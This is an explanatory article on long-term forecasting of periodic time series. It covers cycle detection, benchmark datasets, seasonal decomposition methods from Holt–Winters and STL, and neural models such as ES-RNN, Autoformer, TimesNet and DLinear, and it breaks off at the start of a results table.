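# Periodic-structure modelling and residual cycle forecasting in long-term time-series prediction

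## Periodic time series and the long-term forecasting task

A time series is a sequence of measurements at regular intervals, and many of the series people want to forecast repeat. Hourly electricity use is the standard example. A household draws little power at four in the morning, more at breakfast and most in the evening, with much the same pattern the next day. Electricity use also has a weekly pattern, because offices and factories that run from Monday to Friday use less power at the weekend. Long-term forecasting means predicting such a series hundreds of steps ahead, which for hourly data is a few days to a month.

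In long-term forecasting, the repetition in a series matters more than the latest readings. Suppose a customer is using more power than usual at 6 p.m. on a Monday. That helps in predicting 7 p.m., because the oven will probably still be on, but it helps very little in predicting 6 p.m. thirty days later. That day is a Wednesday, and the customer's record contains many earlier Wednesday evenings to predict from. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) use a similar thirty-day example in *CycleNet* to argue that stable periodicity is the practical foundation of long-range prediction. The repetition mostly determines the forecast's ups and downs, while recent data mostly set its level. For example, a customer who bought an electric car last week will use more power next month too.

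This works only if the pattern repeats with a fixed period. The business cycle, the rise and fall of economic activity, repeats only loosely. One swing may last two years and the next much longer, so a forecaster cannot tell from the date where the economy is in the cycle. Statistics textbooks often reserve "cyclical" for such irregular swings and call fixed-period patterns "seasonal". Papers on neural forecasting, however, use "cycle" for a pattern that repeats after the same number of time steps every time. Residual cycle forecasting, which Lin and colleagues introduced with their CycleNet model, depends on these fixed-length cycles.

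### Inputs, outputs and the simplest forecast

A forecasting model receives the L most recent time steps, its look-back window, and returns forecasts for the next H steps, the horizon. Many series record several variables at once, such as the consumption of several hundred customers, and each variable is called a channel. With D channels, the input is an L × D table and the output is an H × D table. The usual benchmark horizons are 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, and many papers fix the look-back window at 96 steps. On hourly data, that means forecasting up to 30 days ahead from the previous four days.

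*How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026) describes the pipeline that nearly all recent models share. A window slides along one long series, one step at a time, and each position yields a training example of L input steps and the H steps that follow. Neighbouring examples overlap in all but one step, so 18,000 of them contain far less information than 18,000 independent examples would. Most models predict all H values in a single pass. Predicting one step at a time and feeding each prediction back in as input lets errors accumulate.

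The cycle length, W, is the number of time steps in one repetition. In hourly data, W is 24 for a daily cycle and 168 for a weekly one. The phase of a time step is its position within the cycle, usually the step's index modulo W. For a weekly cycle, if step 0 is midnight at the start of a Monday, then 6 p.m. on Tuesday is step 42 and 6 p.m. on the next Tuesday is step 210. Both have phase 42, since 210 = 168 + 42. Subtracting the cycle from the series leaves the residual. If a customer typically uses 3.0 kilowatt-hours at phase 42 and this week used 3.4, the residual is 0.4. The backbone is the model that forecasts the residual. It can be anything from a single linear layer, which computes each output as a weighted sum of the inputs, to a Transformer, the much larger kind of network used in modern language models.

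The simplest way to use a cycle needs no training at all. A seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same phase of the last complete cycle on record:

x̂(t + h) = x(t + h − W·⌈h/W⌉)

Here t is the present, h is the number of steps ahead, and ⌈h/W⌉ is h/W rounded up to a whole number. For the customer above, h = 720 and W = 168, so the ratio rounds up to 5 and the forecast copies the reading from 5 × 168 − 720 = 120 hours before the present, at 6 p.m. last Wednesday. Ait Yahia and colleagues include this forecast in their experiments as a baseline with zero parameters, and it is a sensible minimum standard for more elaborate models. The usual look-back window of 96 hours does not reach back 120 hours, so a model with no other input never receives the reading that the naive forecast copies.

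### Finding the cycle length

Common sense is often enough to identify the cycle lengths in a series. Hourly electricity data, for example, will have daily and weekly cycles of 24 and 168 steps. Two standard tools can confirm such a guess or be used in place of it.

The autocorrelation function compares a series with a copy of itself shifted by k steps, the lag. With N observations and mean m, it is

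r(k) = Σ (x(t) − m)(x(t + k) − m) / Σ (x(t) − m)²

where the upper sum runs over the N − k pairs that exist and the lower one over all N observations. Take the series 2, 6, 4, 0 and write it out three times. Its mean is 3. At lag 1 the autocorrelation is −0.05, at lag 2 it is −0.83, since high values now line up with low ones, and at lag 4 it jumps to 0.67. The peak gives the cycle length. (At lag 8 it is only 0.33, although the match is just as perfect, because fewer pairs remain to add up. In a long record this shrinkage is negligible.)

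When a series has two cycles, the longer one usually gives the higher peak. For example, if a business uses 10 units on each weekday and 4 on each weekend day, the autocorrelation over a long record is 0.3 at a lag of one day, because Friday lines up with Saturday and Sunday with Monday, and 1 at a lag of seven days. Lin and colleagues therefore advise setting W to the lag of the largest peak, and in their plots of the training data those peaks fall at the lengths they had inferred from the sampling rates. Lai, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Long- and Short-Term Temporal Patterns with Deep Neural Networks*, had earlier plotted a few randomly chosen channels from four datasets. Traffic and electricity data repeated daily and weekly, and solar power output also repeated, but daily exchange rates showed hardly any repetition.

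The Fourier transform gets at the same thing by writing the series as a sum of waves. The coefficient

F(k) = Σ x(t)·e^(−2πikt/N)

measures the strength of the wave that completes k full turns in N steps, and such a wave has length N/k. For the twelve-step series above, after subtraction of the mean, the only nonzero coefficients are k = 3 and its mirror image k = 9. Three turns in twelve steps again give a length of 4. Real data are messier. A daily traffic pattern with a morning and an evening peak is not a single smooth wave, so it also produces strong coefficients at lengths of 12 and 8 hours, which an analyst has to recognise as fractions of one 24-hour cycle. The transform can also only pick out lengths that divide the record evenly. In 336 hours the daily wave falls exactly on k = 14, but in 100 hours the nearest choices are 25 and 20, and the daily cycle smears across both.

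### Measuring the error

Before training, researchers standardise each channel: they subtract its mean over the training data and divide by its standard deviation over the same data. A factory and a corner shop then count equally. On this scale they compute the mean squared error and the mean absolute error,

MSE = (1/HD) Σ (x̂ − x)²  and  MAE = (1/HD) Σ |x̂ − x|

summing over all steps and channels and averaging over all test windows. Lower is better in both cases. An MSE of 0.25 corresponds to a typical miss of half a standard deviation.

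MAE and MSE can rank forecasts differently because squaring gives large errors more weight. A forecast that is off by 1 in each of four hours has an MAE of 1 and an MSE of 1. A forecast that is perfect for three hours and off by 4 in the last also has an MAE of 1, but its MSE is 4. The choice of measure also affects what a model learns. Suppose five Wednesday evenings had readings of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, the last because of a fault. The single forecast that minimises MSE is the mean, 2, while the median, 1, minimises MAE. CycleNet trains on squared error, and Lin and colleagues list outliers among its weaknesses because extreme readings similarly distort the average that the model learns.

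In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested a baseline that repeats the last observed value across the whole horizon. On the standardised Electricity dataset, its MSE was 1.59 at 96 hours and 1.65 at 720 hours (thirty days), against 0.14 and 0.20 for a one-layer linear model. Forecasting the training mean at every step would have done better, scoring about 1 if the test period resembled the training period. The squared difference between two uncorrelated readings would average 2. On exchange rates, which have no cycle to exploit, repeating the last value scored 0.081 at 96 days, level with the best linear model and well ahead of the best Transformer at 0.148. The comparison shows that the last reading alone is of little use for forecasting strongly periodic data, but it doesn't show that recent values are useless, since the linear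 model also draws on them.

### The standard datasets

Most of the evidence about periodic models comes from a small set of public datasets. Researchers train on the earliest part of each dataset, choose settings on the next part and test on the latest. The split is 6:2:2 for ETT and usually for PEMS, and 7:1:2 for the rest.

| Dataset | Contents | Interval | Channels | Cycle length W | Collected | Cycles in training part |
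|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | Transformer oil temperature and load, China | 1 hour | 7 | 24 (day) | July 2016 – July 2018 | 360 days |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | The same transformers | 15 min | 7 | 96 (day) | July 2016 – July 2018 | 360 days |
| Electricity | Consumption of individual customers | 1 hour | 321 | 168 (week) | 2012 – 2014 | about 110 weeks |
| Traffic | Road occupancy, San Francisco Bay Area | 1 hour | 862 | 168 (week) | 2015 – 2016 | about 73 weeks |
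| Solar-Energy | Output of solar plants, Alabama | 10 min | 137 | 144 (day) | 2006 | about 255 days |
| Weather | One weather station in Jena, Germany | 10 min | 21 | 144 (day) | 2020 | about 256 days |
| PEMS03 | Traffic flow, California | 5 min | 358 | 288 (day) | Sept – Nov 2018 | about 55 days |
| PEMS04 | Traffic flow, California | 5 min | 307 | 288 (day) | Jan – Feb 2018 | about 35 days |
| PEMS07 | Traffic flow, California | 5 min | 883 | 288 (day) | May – Aug 2017 | about 59 days |
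| PEMS08 | Traffic flow, California | 5 min | 170 | 288 (day) | July – Aug 2016 | about 37 days |

The last column is the number of training rows divided by W. *From Fixed Defaults to Calibrated Activation Policies for Long-Term Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) lists 18,412 training hours for Electricity and 12,280 for Traffic, and a week has 168 hours. The ETT data come from *Informer* (2020), which set the split at twelve, four and four months, so roughly the last four months of the two-year record are unused. The row counts for three of the PEMS sets come from *Do We Really Need Graph Neural Networks for Traffic Forecasting?* (2023), and the figure for PEMS03 assumes the same 6:2:2 split. The "Weather" data in *Informer* are four years of hourly readings from about 1,600 places in the United States and are unrelated to the Jena station data.

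The number of cycles matters because a learned cycle is essentially an average over repetitions. If the deviations from week to week were independent, an average over 110 weeks would have an error of about a tenth of their standard deviation (1/√110). That would be acceptably small, but real deviations persist from one week to the next, so the true error is larger.

The common benchmark datasets are too short for a model to learn a yearly cycle. Even Electricity has only about two years of training data. The Weather record described in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) covers only 2020. Its training data end around the middle of September and its test data run from the second half of October to the end of December, so a model is tested on a season absent from its training data. Lin and colleagues concede that learning a yearly cycle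 might take decades of data. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *LargeST*, complain that the common traffic datasets rarely span more than six months, and offer five years of California data instead.

### How a cycle can change

A forecast built on repetition assumes that the future will repeat the past, and series do not always oblige. Distribution shift is the general name for a change in the statistical behaviour of a series between training and use. For periodic series it helps to write

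x(t) = a + b·q(t mod W) + residual

where q is the pattern, a its level and b its size. The level or size can change, the length W can change, the pattern can slide earlier or later, and the pattern q itself can take a new shape. These faults need different repairs.

Periodic patterns often change in level and size. In one Electricity channel that Lai and colleagues plotted, consumption jumps around the thousandth hour. Liu and colleagues found a slower change in California's rush-hour traffic, which grows from January to May in both the morning and evening peaks, fluctuates over the summer and declines from October.

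The usual remedy is instance normalisation, which rescales each input window by its own mean μ and standard deviation σ and reverses the operation on the forecast:

x′ = (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε),  x̂ = x̂′·√(σ² + ε) + μ

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and x̂′ is the model's forecast on the rescaled data. *Temporal Query Network for Efficient Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this form; the best-known version, RevIN, can also include a trainable scale and offset. If a customer's readings alternate between 100 and 200 and later between 200 and 400, the values in both windows become −1 and +1, so the model can treat them alike. Ait Yahia and colleagues cite results from SparseTSF, a very small periodic model, in which normalisation mattered on ETTh1 and ETTh2 but had little effect on Electricity and Traffic.

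Normalisation can also reduce accuracy. CycleNet's dropped significantly on Solar-Energy, and its developers switched normalisation off for that dataset. They suspect that the long runs of zeros at night caused the drop. A window of 96 ten-minute steps covers only sixteen hours, so its mean depends heavily on how much of the night falls inside it, and normalisation then treats the time of day as a change of level.

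Rescaling does not correct for a change in cycle length. Heart rate varies, and Lin and colleagues warn that CycleNet may be unsuitable for heart recordings because it can learn only a cycle of fixed length. Small errors in length add up quickly. If a cycle lengthens from 24 steps to 25 and the model still uses 24, its peaks are one step early after one repetition, two steps early after two, and close to the real troughs after twelve.

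The phase of a cycle can change while its period stays the same. The change can be gradual, known as phase drift, as when solar panels start producing a little earlier each morning through the spring, or abrupt, as when the clocks change. *ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014* (Trindade, 2015) contains the original electricity records for 370 customers. The records follow Portuguese clock time and give every day 96 quarter-hour readings, even the 23-hour day in March and the 25-hour day in October. The March day shows zeros between 1 and 2 a.m., and the October day combines two hours of consumption in that slot. Using clock time with 96 readings a day keeps breakfast demand at the same phase all year, but it creates a false dip in March and a false spike in October. The phase of lighting demand still shifts with the time of sunset.

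The choice of cycle length W partly determines whether something counts as a change of shape. Liu and colleagues found that weekday traffic in California peaks around 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. and that weekends follow a different curve. With the daily cycle of 288 steps that researchers normally use for the PEMS data, the shape therefore appears to change every Saturday and change back every Monday. A weekly cycle can represent both curves, but it would need 2,016 steps, and the training part of PEMS04 contains only five weeks of data from which to learn them.

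## Seasonal decomposition in statistics, from Holt–Winters to STL

Statisticians had ways of separating the repeating part of a series from the rest long before anyone used neural networks for the job. Most of them start from an additive model,

x(t) = T(t) + S(t) + R(t)

in which T is the trend (the slowly moving level of the series), S is the seasonal component, the statistician's name for the cycle, and R is the remainder. Subtracting S alone leaves T + R, which is the residual in residual cycle forecasting.

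The additive model suits a series whose seasonal swings stay the same size when its level rises. If the swings grow with the level, the multiplicative model x(t) = T(t) · S(t) · R(t), in which S is a ratio, fits better. Nau, in *Slides on forecasting with inflation seasonal adjustment and Winters model*, gives the example of a January index of 89, which means that January is normally at 89% of the monthly average for the surrounding year. Dividing the January value by 0.89 removes the seasonal effect. The two models give different forecasts when the level changes. If a customer uses 130 units in a winter month against a yearly average of 100, and the average then doubles, the additive model forecasts 230 units for the next winter and the multiplicative model 260.

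### Classical decomposition by hand

The oldest method uses only averages, and lecture notes from the University of Southampton date it to the 1920s. The example below covers three years of quarterly electricity use, so W = 4. The series is built from known components so that the method's errors are visible: a trend that starts at 10 and rises by 1 each quarter, a seasonal pattern of −1, +3, +1, −3, and a one-off surge of 8 units in quarter 6.

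| Quarter | Reading | Trend | Reading − trend | Seasonal | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | – | – | −2 | – |
| 2 | 14 | – | – | 6 | – |
| 3 | 13 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 14 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| 5 | 13 | 16 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| 6 | 26 | 17 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 17 | 18 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 8 | 14 | 18 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| 9 | 17 | 18 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| 10 | 22 | 19 | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| 11 | 21 | – | – | 0 | – |
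| 12 | 18 | – | – | −4 | – |

The trend column is a moving average. Any four neighbouring quarters contain each phase once, so their average cancels the seasonal pattern, but its centre falls between two quarters. Averaging two neighbouring averages puts the centre back on a quarter and gives the weights 1/8, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/8. For quarter 3 that is 9/8 + 14/4 + 13/4 + 10/4 + 13/8 = 12. The next column is the series minus the trend, and the seasonal value for each phase is the average of that column at that phase. The second quarter of the year gets (9 + 3)/2 = 6. The four seasonal values here add up to zero. If they did not, the analyst would subtract their mean from each. The remainder is the series minus the trend and the seasonal values.

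The method would have recovered the true pattern exactly without the surge. The surge raises the estimated second-quarter value from 3 to 6, leaves only 3 of the 8 surplus units in the remainder, and makes quarter 10, which was ordinary, show a shortfall of 3.

The trend column is also blank for two quarters at each end, including the end where a forecast has to start. Shortened averages can fill the gap, but according to the Southampton notes they underestimate a trend there, which makes them generally unsatisfactory for forecasting. (Neural forecasters such as Autoformer later applied a similar moving average inside the look-back window.) Classical decomposition also assumes that the seasonal component is the same every year, according to the section *6.3 Classical decomposition* of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook.

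### Holt–Winters smoothing

Holt–Winters smoothing, which dates from 1960, drops that assumption. It keeps a running estimate of the level ℓ, the growth per step g and the seasonal value s of each phase, and corrects all three whenever a reading arrives. In the additive version, which Minitab's *What are the level, trend, and seasonal components for Winters' method?* sets out in slightly different symbols, the updates are

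ℓ(t) = α·(x(t) − s(t−W)) + (1 − α)·(ℓ(t−1) + g(t−1))

g(t) = γ·(ℓ(t) − ℓ(t−1)) + (1 − γ)·g(t−1)

s(t) = β·(x(t) − ℓ(t)) + (1 − β)·s(t−W)

and the forecast is

x̂(t + h) = ℓ(t) + h·g(t) + s(t + h − W·⌈h/W⌉)

The smoothing constants α, β and γ lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the level is 20, the growth 1 and the seasonal value for the coming quarter 3. The forecast is then 24. If the observed value is 28, with α = β = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, the level rises to 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 21 = 23, the growth to 1.2, and the seasonal value to 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 4. The forecast was 4 too low, and the seasonal value rose by 1. In general, the seasonal value changes by β(1 − α) times the forecast error, because the level is updated first and accounts for a share α of the error.

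At β = 0 the starting pattern never changes, and at β = 1 each phase keeps only its most recent deviation from the level. Chatfield (1978), in *The Holt-Winters Forecasting Procedure*, estimated the constants on monthly economic series, six of them seasonal, by minimising the one-step-ahead squared error. The seasonal constant β was 1.0 for four series, 0.8 for one and 0.4 for one, compared with a "typical" value of 0.3 in the earlier literature. Allowing for α, each update adjusted the seasonal pattern by between about 0.3 and 0.7 of the forecast error. Chatfield had asked for series on which a rival method had clearly beaten Holt–Winters, so these values can't be taken as typical.

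One of the six, the number of British television licences, lost its seasonal pattern after four or five years. When Chatfield removed the seasonal part of the model, the mean squared error over the forecast period fell by more than half. Setting β to 0 would not have had the same effect, because the model would have kept applying its initial seasonal pattern.

### STL and seasonal differencing

STL, short for "seasonal and trend decomposition using loess", comes from a 1990 paper by Cleveland and three co-authors. Loess, or local regression, smooths a curve at each point by fitting a straight line (or another simple curve) to the nearest observations, giving the closest ones most weight, and taking the fitted value there. *Improving Accuracy Without Losing Interpretability* (2022) gives pseudocode for STL's inner loop, which runs as follows:

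1. Subtract the current estimate of the trend, which is zero on the first pass.
2. Treat the values at each phase as a short series of their own, such as all the Januaries, and smooth each one by loess. Extend each by one cycle at both ends and put the results back in time order.
3. Some trend may have leaked into this provisional pattern. Extract it with moving averages and another loess, and subtract it. What remains is the seasonal component.
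4. Subtract the seasonal component from the original readings and smooth the result by loess to get a new trend.

An outer loop then reduces the influence of outliers. It divides the size of each remainder by six times the median size to get u, and gives that reading a weight of (1 − u²)² in the next round, or zero if u is 1 or more. A remainder three times the median size gets a weight of 0.56. This works well on a long record, but with only two values at a phase, the method can't identify which one is the outlier. In the quarterly table above, the median size is 1, so quarters 6 and 10 would both get a weight of 0.56.

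The span of the loess in step 2, which the user sets in cycles, determines how quickly the pattern may change. According to comments in Debian's copy of the STL code, the span should be an odd number of at least 3, and more than 6 is recommended. The default in the Python library statsmodels is 7. Its manual page, *Seasonal-Trend decomposition using LOESS (STL)*, reproduces an example from the 1990 paper that uses 29 years of monthly carbon dioxide readings. With a span of 7, the estimate for one January draws on about seven neighbouring Januaries. The R version also has a "periodic" setting, which replaces the smoothing with a plain mean, according to R Documentation's *stl*. All 29 Januaries then share one value, and the pattern is as fixed as in classical decomposition.

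STL decomposes past data but does not itself produce forecasts. OTexts' *6.8 Forecasting with decomposition* gives the standard procedure: subtract the seasonal component, forecast the rest with any non-seasonal method, and add back the last year of the seasonal component. Residual cycle forecasting has the same three steps. OTexts also notes that the usual prediction intervals omit the uncertainty in the seasonal component, on the grounds that it is much smaller than the uncertainty in the rest.

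Seasonal differencing avoids estimating a pattern at all. It replaces each reading by its change since the same phase of the previous cycle,

y(t) = x(t) − x(t − W)

and any pattern that repeats exactly drops out. For the quarterly series the differences are 4, 12, 4, 4, 4, −4, 4, 4. The steady 4 is a year's growth, and the surge appears twice, once on the way up and once a year later on the way down. Seasonal ARIMA models forecast the differenced series from its own recent values and errors, then add the earlier readings back. If the forecast for every difference is zero, the result is the seasonal naive forecast.

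*Predictability Measures for Power Quality Time Series in Medium-Term Forecasting* (Feistel, Domagk and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on 2,807 weekly series from 66 sites in the German transmission grid, mostly measures of voltage and current distortion. Each model used 105 weeks of data to forecast the next 36. The paper measured accuracy by symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE), which divides each absolute error by the average of the forecast and the measured value.

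| Method | Mean sMAPE | Series on which it beat the seasonal naive forecast |
|---|---|---|
| STL, rest by ARIMA | 17.63% | 72.3% |
| STL, rest by simple exponential smoothing | 18.44% | 65.9% |
| Seasonal naive | 18.83% | – |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 18.87% | 57.9% |
| Prophet (trend plus smooth waves) | 19.19% | 57.4% |
| STL, rest by Holt's method | 20.37% | 55.0% |
| STL, rest by straight-line drift | 22.77% | 46.0% |
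| Holt–Winters | 23.89% | 37.8% |

Holt–Winters came last, but probably not because it updates the seasonal pattern, since two years of data contain only two yearly cycles and leave little to update. The bottom three methods all project a trend forward for 36 weeks. Replacing simple smoothing with Holt's method, which adds a trend, made the result nearly two points worse, even though STL handled the seasonal part in both cases. The best method only narrowly beat plain repetition, which is relevant when judging gains reported for more elaborate models.

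### When to fix the pattern and when to update it

The methods differ mainly in how many past cycles they use to estimate the value at each phase of the cycle, and in whether that estimate can change over time.

| Method | Estimate of the value at one phase | Can the pattern change? |
|---|---|---|
| Classical decomposition | Mean over all cycles | No |
| STL, "periodic" | Mean over all cycles | No |
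| STL, finite span | Local regression over nearby cycles | Within the record; forecasts repeat the last cycle |
| Holt–Winters, β > 0 | Average that favours recent cycles | Yes, with every reading |
| Seasonal differencing | The last reading | Yes, every cycle |

CycleNet's cycle table, which stays as it is once training ends, belongs with the fixed patterns.

A long average reduces noise but includes old values that may no longer apply. To see how these effects balance, we can model a single phase, such as Monday at 6 p.m., from one week to the next. The reading in week i is a true value plus noise with variance σ². The true value follows a random walk, moving each week by an independent random step with variance q (here a number, not the pattern). The forecast for next week is the mean of the last n weekly readings.

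The noise contributes σ² from next week's own reading and σ²/n from the mean, or σ²(1 + 1/n) together. For the drift, consider each weekly step separately. The latest step, between this week and next, separates next week's true value from all n values in the mean, so it enters the error in full. The step before it is missing from only n − 1 of them and enters with weight (n − 1)/n, and so on back to 1/n. Independent steps add in variance, which gives

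q·(1² + 2² + … + n²)/n² = q(n + 1)(2n + 1)/(6n)

The expected squared error is therefore

E(n) = σ²(1 + 1/n) + q(n + 1)(2n + 1)/(6n)

With σ² = 1 and q = 0.01, the standard deviation of the weekly step is a tenth of the noise's. Copying last week (n = 1) gives an error of 2.01. Averaging 17 weeks gives about 1.12, and averaging 110 weeks, the training length of the Electricity dataset, gives 1.38. Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives the best n, √(3σ²/q + 1/2), which is 17.3 here. Averaging 110 weeks would be best only if q were about 0.00025, which would make the standard deviation of the weekly step 1.6% of the noise's.

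A frozen average also becomes less accurate after training ends. The true value keeps moving, so the expected squared error grows by q with each additional cycle. The validation and test parts of Electricity cover about 47 weeks. With q = 0.01, a 110-week average that starts with an error of 1.38 would have an error of 1.84 in the last of those weeks, and 17 weeks later it would be no better than copying the previous week.

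Exponential updating does slightly better than the best plain mean. If the estimate absorbs a share k of each miss, its error settles at

σ² + (k²σ² + q)/(k(2 − k))

which for the same noise and drift reaches its minimum of about 1.105 at k = 0.095. The formula also puts Chatfield's estimates in perspective. A share of one third is the best choice when q is a sixth of σ², and the best plain mean would then cover only about four cycles. Since the pattern took roughly a third or more of each miss in all six series, averaging over their whole history would have been a poor choice. The comparison is a rough one, because Holt–Winters has to estimate the level at the same time.

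Real patterns don't follow random walks exactly. A weekly pattern that shifts with the seasons partly returns after a year, so the loss from holding it fixed stops growing. A sudden change causes the full loss at once, and even a method that updates needs several cycles to catch up. The formula is most useful as a reminder to compare the drift per repetition with the noise for any fixed cycle.

### ES-RNN, a learned pattern that keeps updating

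Entrants in the 2018 M4 competition forecast 100,000 series, from hourly to yearly, using only each series' past values. Uber's *M4 Forecasting Competition* reports that pure neural networks did worse than standard methods such as ARIMA and exponential smoothing. Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, won by a solid margin with a hybrid called ES-RNN. Smyl (2020) describes the method in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*. It combines a form of Holt–Winters with a recurrent network, which processes a series step by step and retains information from earlier steps.

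For a series with one cycle, the smoothing part is

ℓ(t) = α·x(t)/s(t) + (1 − α)·ℓ(t−1)

s(t+W) = β·x(t)/ℓ(t) + (1 − β)·s(t)

This is multiplicative Holt–Winters without the growth term, since the network supplies the trend. Each series has its own α, β and W starting values for the seasonal pattern, which makes 14 numbers for a monthly series. All series share the network's weights. Gradient descent adjusts the per-series numbers and the shared weights together to reduce the forecast error.

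The network never receives the raw readings. The program divides an input window by its last level and by the seasonal values, then takes logarithms. It reverses these operations on the output:

x̂ = exp(network output) · level · seasonal value

If the level is 200, the seasonal factor for December is 1.3 and the network's output is 0.05, the December forecast is e^0.05 × 200 × 1.3 ≈ 1.051 × 200 × 1.3 ≈ 273. For hourly data, Smyl used two seasonal patterns at once, with lengths of 24 and 168 hours.

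Smyl had tried removing seasonality before forecasting, using STL on the monthly data from the previous competition, but could not beat the classical methods. A separate decomposition does not take the later forecast into account, and it is likely to be least accurate near the end of a series, where accuracy matters most. The M4 series also came without dates, so the network could not learn from the calendar which readings were from December.

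Joint training created a difficulty, because nothing in the equations stops the level from following the seasons. Smyl added a penalty on abrupt changes in the level's growth, which pushed the seasonal swings into s, and thinks it conceivable that the entry would not have won without this penalty. The entry also averaged the forecasts of many networks, so its win is evidence for the combined method and does not show how much the learned pattern contributed.

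Results were weaker on daily and weekly series. Smyl found that the smoothing constants were still changing when training stopped, and tripled their learning rate after the competition. The constants then settled and accuracy on those series rose to match the best benchmarks, so the speed at which a pattern updates can evidently matter as much as the pattern itself.

CycleNet also learns its cycle by gradient descent together with the forecasting model, but ES-RNN learns only a starting pattern, which each new reading revises. *Industrial Forecasting with Exponentially Smoothed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) objects that ES-RNN's smoothing parameter is fixed over time, which may limit it on series whose behaviour changes. A β suited to calm years will indeed adapt slowly after a sudden break, although each new reading still updates the pattern. In *ES-dRNN*, Smyl, Dudek and Pełka (2021)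 later extended the approach to electricity demand with three seasonal patterns.

The hybrid still does best in more recent tests. In *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), ES-RNN ranked first on 2,400 monthly and 1,200 quarterly series. On the monthly series, its average error, scaled by that of a naive forecast, was 0.870, against 0.897 for ARIMA and 1.514 for a plain recurrent network. ARIMA, a good statistical method, had about 3% more error than the hybrid, and the plain network had 74% more.

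## Decomposition inside the input window in Autoformer, DLinear and SparseTSF

STL decomposes a whole record, often many years long. The neural forecasters of 2021 to early 2024 instead decomposed each look-back window on its own. For every forecast, such a model splits the latest 96 or 336 steps into parts and forecasts from those parts. It uses nothing from before the window except what it learned in training. More accurate models have since replaced these forecasters, which now serve mostly as baselines. *FourStat* (2026), an anomaly detection method, uses Autoformer and FEDformer as baselines, and *vLinear* (2026), a newer linear forecaster, uses DLinear and TimesNet.

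### Autoformer and FEDformer

In *Autoformer*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2021) built the split into the layers of a Transformer. A moving average gives the trend, and the seasonal part is what remains. *Spatio-Temporal Wind Speed Forecasting using Graph Networks and Novel Transformer Architectures* (2022) writes this as

trend = AvgPool(Padding(x)),  seasonal = x − trend

The padding adds values at both ends of the window so that the average can be computed at every step. By default the average covers 25 steps, which on hourly data is one hour more than a day. It therefore includes one phase of the daily cycle twice and every other phase once, so only 1/25 of the cycle remains in the trend.

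At other sampling rates the same average behaves very differently. An average over K steps multiplies a smooth wave of length W by

sin(πK/W) / (K·sin(π/W))

For a daily wave in quarter-hourly data (W = 96), this factor is 0.89, so the "trend" contains 89% of the wave and the "seasonal" part only 11%. For a weekly wave in hourly data, the trend contains 96%. The split separates slow movements from fast ones, so a cycle can end up in either part.

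Autoformer also changed the attention mechanism. In a standard Transformer, attention compares every time step with every other and replaces each one by a weighted average of all the steps, in which the best matches count most. Autoformer compares the whole series with shifted copies of itself:

1. The network computes three learned versions of the series, called queries, keys and values.
2. For each lag τ it computes a score, R(τ) = Σ query(t) · key(t − τ). A fast Fourier transform gives the scores for all lags at once.
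3. It keeps only the lags with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights that add up to 1. According to *A Review of the Long Horizon Forecasting Problem in Time Series Analysis* (2025), the number of lags it keeps grows with the logarithm of the series length.
4. It shifts the values by each of these lags, moving whatever falls off one end to the other end, and adds up the shifted copies using the weights.

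If the series 2, 6, 4, 0 is again written out three times, and a fault turns the second 6 into a 9, lags 4 and 8 score highest. Averaging the copies shifted by 4 and 8 steps replaces the 9 with (6 + 6)/2 = 6 and each remaining 6 with (6 + 9)/2 = 7.5. The operation is thus a kind of seasonal average over the few cycles that fit into the window.

The decoder, the part of the network that produces the output, receives the trend and seasonal parts of the second half of the window. Placeholders extend both into the future, using the window's mean for the trend and zeros for the seasonal part. Each layer then refines the seasonal part, uses moving averages to extract any trend that appears in it, and adds that to the running trend. The forecast is the sum of the final seasonal part and the accumulated trend. Wu and colleagues reported a 38% relative improvement on six benchmarks.

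FEDformer (2022) kept the decomposition but mixed moving averages of several widths, so the split depends less on any single width. It also replaced attention with operations on the coefficients of Fourier transforms or wavelets, which are short waves that describe local patterns. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?* that research on such models examined periodicity only on data that resembled the training data.

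### TimesNet

TimesNet (2023) uses a Fourier transform to select the few strongest cycle lengths in each window, then folds the window into a two-dimensional array for each length. For a window of 96 hours and a cycle of 24, the array has one column per day and one row per hour of the day. *Time Series Foundation Models and Deep Learning Architectures* (2024) describes the columns as holding the variation within a cycle and the rows as holding the variation between cycles.

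TimesNet processes the array with two-dimensional convolutions, the small sliding filters used in image recognition. A 3 × 3 filter centred on Tuesday at 6 p.m. covers 5, 6 and 7 p.m. on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. A one-dimensional filter would need to be 51 steps wide to cover the same readings in the original series. TimesNet then unfolds each array and adds up the results, giving stronger cycles more weight.

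*Forecasting as Rendering* (2026) presents TimeGS, which still folds the series into two dimensions. The paper reports that accuracy drops significantly when a linear layer or a small network works on the unfolded series instead. This test doesn't isolate the effect of folding, because the replacements are also much simpler networks. A plain convolutional network on the folded series also did worse than the full model, so some of the loss must come from the change of network.

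### The linear layer that beat the Transformers

Zeng and colleagues suspected that the Transformers' reported gains had little to do with attention. The Transformers predict the whole horizon at once, but their papers had compared them with older models that predict one step at a time and accumulate errors. For a fair test, Zeng and colleagues used a single linear layer that also maps the input window directly to the whole horizon, with the same weights for all channels.

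The linear model also has two variants. NLinear subtracts the last value in the window from every value in it, then adds it back to the forecast. DLinear uses Autoformer's 25-step moving average to split the window into a trend and a seasonal part, applies a separate linear layer to each, and adds the two outputs. The table gives the MSE at the shortest and longest horizons.

| Dataset | Horizon | Linear | DLinear | NLinear | FEDformer | Autoformer |
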